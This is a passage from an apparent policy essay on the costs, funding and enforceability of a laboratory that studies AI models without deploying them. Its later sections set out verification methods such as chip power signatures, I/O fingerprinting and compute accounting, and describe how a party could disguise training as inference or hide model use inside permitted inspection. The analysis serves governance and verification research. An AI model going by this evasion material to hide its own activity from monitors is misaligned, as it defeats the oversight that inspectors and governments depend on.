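| 0.7 | 0.5 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
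| 0.99 | 0.5 | 50 | 33.6 | 2.0 | 17.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 50 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 50 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Once AI is already fast, making it faster changes the gap only slightly. Raising the AI speedup s from 50 to infinity widens the gap from 4.3 to 5. With s at 50, reducing the rival's human work from 10% to 1% widens it to 17. The programme can narrow the gap to 1.8 if AI accelerates 80% of its work, for instance by labelling features and analysing experiments, but people still have to learn the results.

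The same figures show how long a lead might last. Suppose the programme starts ahead by as much work as it could do in a year without AI. If the rival worked 8.5 times as fast as before and the programme 2.0 times as fast, the rival would catch up in about eight weeks. With a p of 0.7, it would need nearly ten months. A government relying on a lead to protect its programme would therefore want to know how much of the rival's work still depends on people.

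Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results give a very rough idea of p for software. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, the formula gives a p of about 0.36, so even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about 56%. This calculation treats coding activity as a measure of speed and uses the largest reported increase, so it is closer to a sanity check than an estimate. Still, 0.36 is far below the 0.9 assumed for the rival.

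The law also assumes a fixed amount of work in which one step waits for another. Real teams can start a second project while the first is in review, and AI can make it worthwhile to do jobs nobody would have attempted before. Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Such work increases a rival's output even if its main projects finish no sooner.

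### Whether the human share will shrink

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that slow adoption limits everyone. Developers have to turn a new method into a product, and people and organisations then have to change how they work, which can take decades. If this is right, a rival with a much faster laboratory may change the world only slightly faster. Suppose testing and approval take up most of a drug project, so AI can accelerate 20% of the rival's work and 10% of the programme's. With s at 50, the rival is only about 1.12 times as fast as the programme.

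Their argument is less reassuring about internal use, where an organisation runs a model without releasing it. A laboratory that uses AI to build its next model doesn't have to wait for hospitals or schools to change. It still has to change its own habits, as Anthropic's review bottleneck shows, but its engineers want the tools and its managers can reorganise the work quickly. A rival could therefore get far ahead in AI research while the rest of the economy hardly changed.

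Anthropic expects the human steps to keep shrinking. It thinks people will first stop writing code and only review it, and AI is already taking over some of the reviewing. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. Automating review would relieve the bottleneck, but people would know less about their own systems. One employee said that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

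Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and had its models propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how each session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at this kind of decision, but a laboratory that let them make all such decisions would apparently lose many good choices as well as bad ones.

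CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that an extreme acceleration may be hard to rule out or to detect in advance. If the rival automates most of its remaining human work, a study-only programme cannot fully match it. The programme can automate more of its extraction and testing, but people would still have to spend time learning.

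## What a study-only lab costs and who would pay for it

A study-only programme pays most of what a rival pays to develop a model, but it has no customers to cover the cost. How much money it needs depends mainly on whether it trains its own frontier models, and also on how much it can copy from laboratories that have already trained such models.

### What training costs

Outsiders could only estimate these costs until Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. A company must publish this document before it sells shares to the American public. US rules require audited annual accounts but allow unaudited half-year figures, and Anthropic warns on the cover page that the information is incomplete and may change. OpenAI has not published anything comparable. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026,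 and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that it has since postponed its listing until next year.

The final training run, which produces the finished model, is a small part of the bill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of this, or 10%, went to final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic data, which is training material that models generate. These are estimates for one company in one year. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's run, for example, from the likely size of the computing cluster, the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip.

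Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Claude's work inside the company. The filing doesn't give separate figures for the three, so outsiders can't tell how much a lab would save by training models without using them.

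Epoch AI also found that the cost of a final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year across 45 models that were among the largest of their time. At that rate, if one of the largest runs cost $100 million in 2024, its counterpart in 2026 would cost $576 million. These figures include energy and the wear on chips that the developer owns. Estimates based on the price of renting chips are about twice as high.

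A programme that copies known methods can avoid many failed experiments. Epoch AI points out that if most spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. But laboratories have become more secretive about their methods, and such a programme will usually study a model somewhat behind the best.

### Twenty petabytes of activity

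Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind, gives an idea of what inspection costs. It covers every layer of two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B (about two and nine billion parameters), and selected layers of a larger one. According to *Gemma Scope* (2024), the main release has more than 400 autoencoders and more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. DeepMind trained each autoencoder on between 4 and 16 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

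Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computing for this as it had used to train Gemma 2 9B, and stored about 20 pebibytes of the models' activity, or 22.5 million gigabytes. The storage is so large because researchers record a long list of numbers at every layer for every token:

storage = tokens × layers × numbers per layer × bytes per number

Suppose a model produces 10,000 numbers per token in each of its 100 layers, and researchers store each number in two bytes. Saving this activity for ten billion tokens would take 20 petabytes, or 20 million gigabytes. The text itself would fit in about 40 gigabytes, so the saved activity would be about 500,000 times as large. Researchers can discard the activity and recalculate it when they need it, but then they pay for more computing.

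The computing was cheap by the standards of frontier AI. *Gemma Scope* puts it at more than 20% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, or roughly 6.3 × 10²² operations. A data-centre chip that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 44,000 hours, costing around $130,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Training autoencoders is probably less efficient, because the chips sit idle while stored activity loads, but a university could afford even ten times that price.

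The next release, Gemma Scope 2, was considerably larger. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data for it and trained autoencoders and related tools with more than a trillion parameters in total. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte a month, storing that much data would cost $2.2 million a month. The largest model Gemma Scope 2 covers has 27 billion parameters, which is small compared with frontier models.

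Nobody knows whether inspecting a frontier model would also take 15% of its training compute. The share could fall, because an autoencoder can train on far less text than the model did. It could rise if larger models contain many more features, or if researchers want to trace how the features work together.

### One possible budget

The table shows the annual budget, in millions of dollars, for each of three kinds of programme. The first develops its own training methods, the second copies known methods, and the third downloads an open-weight model.

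| Cost | Own methods | Known methods | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Failed and exploratory runs | 2,700 | 300 | 0 |
| Computing for interpretability | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Staff | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Laboratory confirmation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 3,390 | 990 | 390 |

The budget assumes one final training run every two years, at $600 million. The first programme spends nine times as much on other runs as on the final run, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. The second spends the same amount on other runs as on the final run, which is optimistic. Interpretability is budgeted at 15% of the cost of the final run, doubled to pay for the randomised baselines that Heap and colleagues recommend.

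The last two lines are guesses, based on 400 people at $500,000 each, including overheads, and 100 claims a year that cost an average of $1 million each to test. A computer can check a proof for almost nothing, but one large trial in patients could use up the whole confirmation budget. Leading AI researchers can also earn much more than $500,000.

The second programme would spend $600 million a year on making models. Anthropic is spending at about 20 times that rate on training, research and internal use. A funder who expects a $1 billion programme to study the most capable models may therefore be disappointed.

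A programme could avoid most of the training cost by studying specialised scientific models instead of general ones. All three of the new, confirmed findings in the published cases came from small networks, and none came from the large general models that would be the most expensive items in the budget. General models may contain knowledge that specialised ones lack, but a funder would have to pay for them without knowing whether they do.

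### What a deployer earns back

Anthropic lost money for years before its customers began to cover its costs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives these figures from the filing, in millions of dollars:

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41 | 551 |
| 2024 | 386 | 2,980 |
| 2025 | 4,585 | 8,060 |
| First half of 2026 | 16,286 | 693 |

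The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports in its headline, is a poor measure of these costs. About $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, recorded because the company's rise in value made its investors' convertible notes worth more.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, marketing and partner fees. That comes to nearly $11 billion for the half-year, in which Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. Customers are therefore paying for much of the next model. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter.

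A study-only programme would avoid the costs of serving and selling models, but it would also give up revenue that exceeds those costs. It would run losses like Anthropic's in 2023 and 2024, without gaining the customers that Anthropic later did.

Deployment may still fail to pay for itself. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice the company's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that revenue rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which is about $67 billion a year, though he considers the growth slow by the company's standards.

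A company that deploys its models can also spend far more than it earns. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. Investors covered the difference because they expected much larger revenue later. A study-only programme would lack both current revenue and the prospect of future revenue, and lacking the prospect may matter more.

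Users also give a deployer information. Some let it train on their conversations, and many report errors that its own testers would not have thought to look for. Error reports matter less to a study-only programme, which never uses its models' answers. But if a chemist notices that a model keeps getting a difficult question right, that gives researchers a good place to start inspecting the model. A study-only programme could pay specialists to look for such cases, though it could hardly afford to hire as many people as use a popular product for free.

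### The price of one finding

Dividing the three budgets by the number of confirmed findings gives the average price of each:

| Findings a year | Own methods | Known methods | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.4 billion | $1 billion | $390 million |
| 10 | $340 million | $100 million | $39 million |
| 100 | $34 million | $10 million | $3.9 million |

Together, the prominent published cases produced less than one new, confirmed finding a year, so reaching the bottom row would require a very large improvement.

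An extra finding can cost much less than the average one because most of the budget is fixed. Suppose the $1 billion programme delivers ten findings a year and confirmation is its slowest stage. If spending another $100 million on laboratories doubled the number of findings, the average cost would fall from $100 million to $55 million per finding.

Whether $10 million or even $100 million is too much depends on what the findings are worth, and when. Suppose a finding identifies a target for a new drug, and the programme licenses it to a company in return for a share of sales. The value of the licence today is

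value = q × [R/(1 + i)¹² + R/(1 + i)¹³ + … + R/(1 + i)²¹]

Here q is the chance that a drug reaches the market, R is the yearly royalty, and i is the discount rate, which lowers the value of later payments. The company sells the drug from the 12th year to the 21st. If sales are $2 billion a year and the royalty is 5%, R is $100 million. If q is one in 20 and i is 10%, the licence is worth about $11 million.

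These figures are invented, and $2 billion a year would make the drug a considerable success. Even so, the $1 billion programme would need about 93 such findings a year to cover its costs, and it would spend $11 billion before receiving its first royalty. A government might use a discount rate of 3%, which would raise the value of each licence to about $31 million. It might also count the benefit to patients, which could be much larger than any royalty.

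Many true findings would earn far less. The theorem about knots has no obvious buyer. New antibiotics often sell poorly because doctors keep them in reserve to slow the spread of resistance, so even the antibiotic class might not have made a laboratory much money.

A new material can be valuable without earning its discoverer anything. In 1980, John Goodenough's team at the University of Oxford described a cobalt-based electrode that made rechargeable lithium batteries much more powerful. In 1991 Sony began selling batteries that used it, and making them became a huge industry, but Goodenough received no royalties. An investor who needed a return would have lost money on his work, even though a funder interested in batteries would have been right to support it.

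A study-only programme's discoveries may be particularly hard to own, because they are facts about the world. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the US Supreme Court rejected patents based on a natural relationship between levels of a drug's by-products in the blood and the right dose. A company that learned from a model that certain DNA fragments signal Alzheimer's disease might have similar trouble patenting the link. It could patent a new molecule or perhaps a specific test, or it could keep the finding secret, which would make independent confirmation harder.

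### A company with no product

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best evidence that a laboratory can raise billions without selling anything. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two others in 2024. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI has no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion.

In July 2026, SSI and NVIDIA (2026) announced that Nvidia had invested in SSI after getting rare access to its unpublished research, but they did not disclose the amount. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's figures of $5 billion from Nvidia and $8 billion in total, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. Either total would fund the programme, at $1 billion a year, for at least seven years.

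But SSI, unlike a study-only laboratory, intends to build a system that somebody will use. Its stated aim is "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a system that surpasses people intellectually. Its investors are paying for a product that doesn't exist yet, and they might be much less patient with a laboratory that promised never to offer one.

SSI's founder, Sutskever, has had doubts about waiting. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that staying out of the market protects a laboratory from competition that forces it into difficult trade-offs, so it can concentrate on research and release something only when it is ready. But he also said that the research might take longer than expected, and that people needed to see powerful AI at work because reading about it would not convey what it was like. He had come to attach more importance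 to releasing it gradually.

The second set of reasons would also count against a study-only programme. If the programme kept a very capable model to itself, the public and politicians would know little about what the model could do, and it might be harder to explain why anyone should pay for caution.

Sutskever had also argued that AI was returning to an "age of research", in which simply making models larger would bring fewer fundamental advances. But even a small laboratory with good ideas may still need a huge computer. SSI announced with the Nvidia deal that its research was now worth scaling up and that it would have ten times as much computing within 12 months. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* adds that SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips.

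*Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that one investor expected SSI's first model in August 2026 and that a partner at another backer hinted at early access to an important new model. SSI does not seem to have released a model since.

### Goodfire and LawZero

Goodfire, the interpretability company behind Silico, raised $150 million in February 2026. Its daily work is closer to that of a study-only laboratory, because it mostly inspects models that others trained and so avoids the largest costs in the budget. But its investors expect it to earn money by selling tools and research to organisations that build or use models. The $150 million would cover less than five months of the $390 million programme.

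LawZero is a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 with about $30 million from donors, enough to pay for about 11 days of the $1 billion programme. It wants to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The plan shares Microscope AI's caution about agents, but LawZero intends people to ask the system questions and use its answers, for example to judge whether an action that another AI proposes is dangerous. In safety researchers' terms, that makes it closer to an oracle than to a microscope.

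The three organisations raised very different amounts. SSI promised a superintelligence, Goodfire a business and LawZero a safer kind of AI. In this small sample, funding seems to increase with the size of the product investors hope for, which suggests a programme that rules out a product would find it harder to raise money.

### Who would pay

Private investors have shown that they can wait for a product. Singh reports that 29 "neolabs", new companies that put research before immediate sales, raised a combined $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35% of them had a commercial product, so at least 19 raised money with nothing to sell. But these companies can still decide to release a product. A study-only lab that kept this option would attract more investors, but its promise not to deploy would be less believable.

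Investors can also lose interest. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #193* described OpenAI as struggling to raise funds, although it ended up with a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the maker of ChatGPT can have trouble raising money, a lab that depends on new investment every few years takes a serious risk.

Donors don't need a return, so they are a more natural source of money. They could easily pay for a team that studies downloaded models, but few could pay $1 billion every year. Anthropic's move to the stock market may create more donors. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company and warned about the dangers of AI, has pledged to donate his equity. Gifts like this would make a programme's income depend on the success of the companies it was meant to offer an alternative to.

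Governments have the best reason to pay, because they can value a finding that nobody can patent. More than 20 countries already fund CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, at well over $1 billion a year, though its discoveries may never earn money. Governments also run hospitals and research institutes where a study-only lab could test its findings.

A state that paid for the programme could raise the money from companies that deploy AI. A 1.5% levy on revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace would raise about $1 billion a year. But the programme would then depend on direct use staying profitable, and the companies would have reason to lobby against it. A parliament might also lose patience if the programme published a few findings a year while a rival country was using models to design drugs. Government funding would be easier to defend if an agreement with rivals protected the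 programme's lead.

Licensing could supplement any of these sources, but it could hardly fund a new programme by itself. The first drug royalties might take more than a decade, and a laboratory that depended on them would have a reason to favour findings it could own. The laboratory could earn money sooner by inspecting models for companies that deploy them, as Goodfire does, but this would help the rivals it hoped to replace.

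### Studying somebody else's model

A programme that downloads an open-weight model can start inspecting it on the first day. Using a downloaded model instead of training one reduces the annual cost in the invented budget from $990 million to $390 million. A smaller programme with sixty people at $300,000 each, $10 million for laboratory tests and $2 million for computing and storage would cost $30 million a year, about as much as LawZero's founding donations. If it confirmed one finding a year, each finding would cost $30 million, compared with $1 billion in the programme that trains its own models.

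Open-weight models lag the best closed ones, but perhaps not by much. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. A year earlier, using different measures, it had estimated about one year. Both estimates concern general capability, so a model that has almost caught up on average could still know much less about a particular area of chemistry. The gap may also have changed since then.

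A three-month delay is short compared with the time inspection takes. In the invented programme from the first section, people acted on a finding 24 months after work on the model began. If the programme instead used a comparable open-weight model that appeared three months after its own would have finished training, they would act after 27 months. The funder would save 60% of the cost and wait one-eighth longer.

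But the cheaper programme would give up control over training. Researchers who train their own model can save copies at different stages, as the chess project did when it compared stronger and weaker versions of AlphaZero. They can also leave out certain data to see whether a finding still holds, or train again from a different starting point. Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't know what data it was trained on, so it's hard to tell whether a feature reflects a discovery or something already published in an obscure paper.

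A few developers publish more than the parameters. The Pythia models that Heap and colleagues studied come with their training data and many versions saved during training, which is why interpretability researchers like them. But the models are small and old, so they are better for testing methods than for making new scientific discoveries.

Downloading a model also gives a programme no exclusive advantage, because any rival can use the same model directly and the programme cannot keep it out of circulation. But inspecting a model that thousands of companies already run adds little danger, apart from what the resulting knowledge might help people do.

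The most valuable knowledge may exist only in models that outsiders cannot download. When OpenAI published its 722 mathematical manuscripts, it had not released the model that wrote them. Developers also have strong reasons to withhold the parameters of systems that can break into well-protected networks. An open-weight programme would have to wait until someone released a model with the same knowledge. By then, the original developer might have been using that knowledge for months.

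## What an agreement not to deploy would need

A study-only programme can proceed slowly if its rivals are far behind or have agreed not to deploy. Olah's version relied on a strong lead, but rivals eventually catch up. An agreement could last longer than a lead, provided each side has a reason to keep it and some way to tell whether the others are keeping it.

### Why one side's restraint may not last

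Suppose two laboratories, A and B, have equally good models, and each must decide once whether to study its model or deploy it. If both study, each gains 3. If only one deploys, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. If both deploy, they compete and each gains 1. If either deploys, there is also a probability p of a disaster that lowers each laboratory's payoff by 10, so both expected payoffs fall by 10p.

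| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff | If p = 0.05 | If p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Study | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Deploy | Study | 4 − 10p | 3.5 | 2 |
| Study | Deploy | −10p | −0.5 | −2 |
| Deploy | Deploy | 1 − 10p | 0.5 | −1 |

When p is 0.05, A does better by deploying whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both deploy and end up with 0.5 each, although they could have had 3. This holds for any p below 0.1.

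Above 0.1, A prefers to study as long as B does too. But if B deploys, A should still deploy, because both already face the danger and A would only be giving up the benefits. Mutual restraint and mutual deployment are then both stable, and trust decides between them. If A thinks B will study with probability q, A should study only when

q > 1 / (10p)

A needs to be more than 50% confident that B won't deploy if p = 0.2, and more than 83% confident if p = 0.12. Each side's beliefs about p also matter. If A thinks the danger is 20% but knows that B thinks it is 5%, A should expect B to deploy and will then deploy as well.

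An agreement can change the payoffs by adding a penalty. If inspectors catch a deployer with probability d and the penalty is F, the expected payoff from deploying falls by d × F. At p = 0.05, mutual restraint becomes stable once d × F exceeds 0.5. With a penalty of 2, inspectors would have to catch more than a quarter of violations. They would have to catch more than half to make studying the better choice even for a laboratory that expects its rival to cheat. Somebody would still have to be willing to punish both sides at once.

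The game leaves out several things that could help or hurt an agreement. Real rivals choose repeatedly, so they can punish each other. At p = 0.05, a cheater gains 0.5 in the first year but loses 2.5 in each later year if the other side responds by deploying. That should deter cheating, unless a year of direct use gives the cheater a lead that nobody can close. There are also more than two real rivals. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of keeping the agreement, there is only a 59% chance that all five will. The game also treats a second deployer as adding no danger, which probably understates the value of holding back alone.

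The most questionable assumption is that each side gains more when both study their models than when both deploy them. This may not be true for companies that earn billions from their models. If mutual deployment were worth 5 to each side before the risk of disaster, both would prefer it to mutual study whenever p was below 0.2, and they would have no reason to sign the agreement.

### Three kinds of rule

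Agreements to limit AI can restrict training, use, or the conditions of use:

| Rule | What a study-only programme could do | What its rivals could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban: nobody trains models above a certain size | Inspect existing models and train small ones | Use existing models |
| No-use rule: anyone may train the models it covers, but nobody may put them to work | Train and inspect any model | The same |
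| Conditional use: anyone may use a model that passes certain tests | Train and inspect any model | Use any model that passes |

Only the no-use rule fits Microscope AI, because it allows training but takes away the advantage of rivals who would rather use their models directly. A conditional rule might make those rivals more careful, but they would still be faster.

A training ban does nearly the opposite of what a study-only programme needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed draft of such a ban. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². People could keep using existing models. Training the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B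 took roughly four and five times the upper limit, respectively, so a study-only programme could inspect them but could not train its own equivalent.

The thresholds would hardly affect programmes that study small scientific models. A chip that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 290 days to reach the lower threshold, whereas the networks behind the knot theorem and the yeast experiments trained within hours.

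Scher and colleagues have a good reason for controlling training rather than use. They expect controls on use to be more invasive, and governments need those as well as controls on further training once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe if run. A no-use rule would require governments to take on this harder task from the beginning.

### Why non-use is hard to enforce

Under a no-use rule, every party keeps the model it has promised not to use. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive, so inspectors who find one copy can't rule out others.

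Breakout time is the time between deciding to break an agreement and benefiting from the violation. Under a training ban, it can be fairly long. At the chip speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 50,000 chips for about two months, during which other countries might notice and respond. Even so, Scher and colleagues worry that allowing chips to exist at all makes the breakout time too short. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to break out if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them. Under a no-use rule, a laboratory already has the chips and the model, and could start using the model within hours.

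The temptation to break the agreement would also grow. A training ban is meant to hold capabilities roughly where they are, but a no-use rule lets every party add better models to its store each year. After five years, the first party to cheat could gain far more than it could have at the start.

Much of the most valuable use of models happens inside laboratories, where outsiders cannot see it. An unreleased model wrote OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, and the company could have kept the results to itself. An agreement that covered only public release would not cover internal uses such as designing better models, which rivals may fear most. Employees would know about such use, so protecting whistleblowers might expose more violations than any monitoring device.

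Studying a model could also hide its deployment, because researchers have to run a model to study it. Suppose an agreement lets a laboratory run ten billion tokens of text through a model each year, about as many as one of the larger *Gemma Scope* autoencoders trained on. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 mathematical problems. If each attempt took two million tokens, an assumed figure, the whole project would have used eight billion, which is within the allowance. A laboratory asking a few thousand important questions would be much harder for inspectors to notice than a service with millions of customers.

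If laboratories also use AI assistants for the inspection, the agreement would have to list which models may run and for what purpose.

### Telling training, inspection and use apart

Researchers have made progress in recognising what a chip is doing from its electricity use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second samples, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from other computing with 97% accuracy, on models it had not seen. Training was particularly easy to recognise because the chip regularly pauses to update the parameters.

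They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. After they strengthened the detector, it caught at least 99% of the training disguised by three of these methods, even though it had not seen the method being tested before. This is impressive for a laboratory test on one chip, but a large data centre has tens of thousands of chips, and its owner can keep looking for new ways to disguise training.

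A meter for a whole data centre is easier to install but also easier to fool. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three decision rules on modelled power traces, including five loads that weren't training but had a similar rhythm. All five scored as training, including ordinary inference arriving in regular bursts.

Misclassifying a model's use as training causes false alarms under a training ban, which waste inspectors' time. Under a no-use rule, the same mistake could let a cheater escape, because training is allowed and a laboratory secretly using its model would want that use to look like training. Most of this research examines whether somebody can hide training behind permitted use. A no-use agreement needs methods that detect use hidden behind permitted training, and the existing methods may not work equally well for that.

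Other methods use the chip's own instruments. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses physical readings that are always available and don't slow the chip. It compares its approach with WAVE, another system, which distinguished families of inference with 87–93% accuracy. WAVE's task is closer to what a no-use agreement needs, since inspection and direct use are both inference, but its monitoring added 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

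Even a perfect reading of the chip might not be enough to tell whether a model is being studied or deployed. A researcher who wants to see which features respond to a chemistry question and a chemist who wants the answer can run exactly the same calculation and differ only in what they do with the result.

For this reason, inspectors may learn more from what enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of all this traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust. The method does not detect undeclared chips, and the record alone would not show whether the work was allowed. But an agreement could require laboratories to run models only on texts from a registered list, and inspectors could compare the record with that list.

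A registered list would suit most feature extraction, which uses existing text. It would hinder experiments like the one on Dallas and Texas, where researchers change the model's activity and see how it answers. It could also let a laboratory get useful answers from the model, since a list of a billion texts might contain useful questions whose answers the laboratory could read from the model's next-word predictions.

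Limits on how much data can leave a cluster have a similar weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to one another but slow connections to the outside. The slow connections could carry text, but the chips could not efficiently join a larger training run. For a no-use rule, the limit would have to stop valuable answers while letting findings through, but a valuable answer, such as the formula of a drug molecule, can take up less space than a page of feature labels.

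*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests compute accounting. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors re-run some of the declared work to check that the results match. If the register accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few are left for a secret training run. But secretly using a trained model takes fewer chip-hours than training one. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If 1% were unaccounted for, those 876,000 chip-hours would be enough to run 100 chips all year. The re-runs also need a data centre that all parties trust with their secrets, which the paper calls a tall order.

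All of these methods work only if inspectors know where the chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes ways to find chips in unknown locations, including satellite images, suppliers' records, and checks of building plans for hidden rooms, which the International Atomic Energy Agency already does at nuclear sites. Spreading a project over many small sites makes its chips harder to find.

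| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw of one chip | Whether the chip is training a model, running one or doing other work | Good laboratory results on one type of chip |
| Power draw of a data centre | Activity with the rhythm of training | Other loads can imitate it |
| The chip's own readings | Training, and with slower methods some types of inference | Research stage |
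| Records of inputs and outputs | Whether a laboratory ran what it declared | Proposed design |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the register is honest | Needs a data centre that all sides trust |
| Inspections, cameras and satellite images | Hidden chips and tampering | Familiar tools, but inspectors need a right of access |

The recordings cited in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) include training hidden inside workloads declared as inference. But their categories are training, inference and non-AI work, with no separate category for interpretability.

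Physical control may therefore be more reliable than detection. The parties could train the most capable models in a jointly guarded data centre and encrypt the parameters with a key that neither side holds in full. Researchers from both sides could inspect the models there, but neither side could run them without the other. Training inside the facility matters because a party that brought in a finished model could have kept a copy. The centre would be expensive, and each side would have to reveal its training methods to its main competitor or find a way to shield them.

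### What existing proposals would allow

None of the prominent proposals would ban the use of AI. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI but stop anyone from training much better models, possibly for decades. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. After three years, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one that would have needed 27 times as many at the start. Outside monitored sites, nobody could assemble more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the upper threshold.

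An earlier paper from the same institute, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes a broader halt. It recommends that governments first build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI activities, and later use it to stop both the development and the deployment of frontier systems. The halt would restrain rivals who use their models directly, but it would also prevent a study-only programme from training new models. The same means could enforce a rule against using models equally well, so a government interested in Microscope AI has reason to support building them.

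*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on deterrence instead. It describes countries holding back because rivals threaten to sabotage any project that might give one of them a dominant position. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, this is stable only if countries can see one another's projects well enough and are able to disrupt them. Security has to keep models away from criminals but still be weak enough for foreign governments to monitor the projects.

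A study-only programme needs excellent security, because whoever stole its model could deploy it. But its data centre would look from the outside like that of a rival preparing to deploy. Another country could sabotage it by mistake, or because it didn't believe the programme's promise not to deploy. Deterrence sets no rule that the programme could cite in its defence, so it would probably have to invite foreign inspectors anyway.

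Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for less in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Companies could still use their models, so his proposal is a form of conditional use. But evaluators working inside a laboratory would be well placed to see how its staff use unreleased models, the information a no-use agreement would most depend on.

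### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary US accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It does not forbid any kind of use. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and that the government does not appoint a shared auditor.

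The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. A company could meet all these deadlines and still use its models as much as it liked. But the auditors might gain experience that could later help with a stricter agreement.

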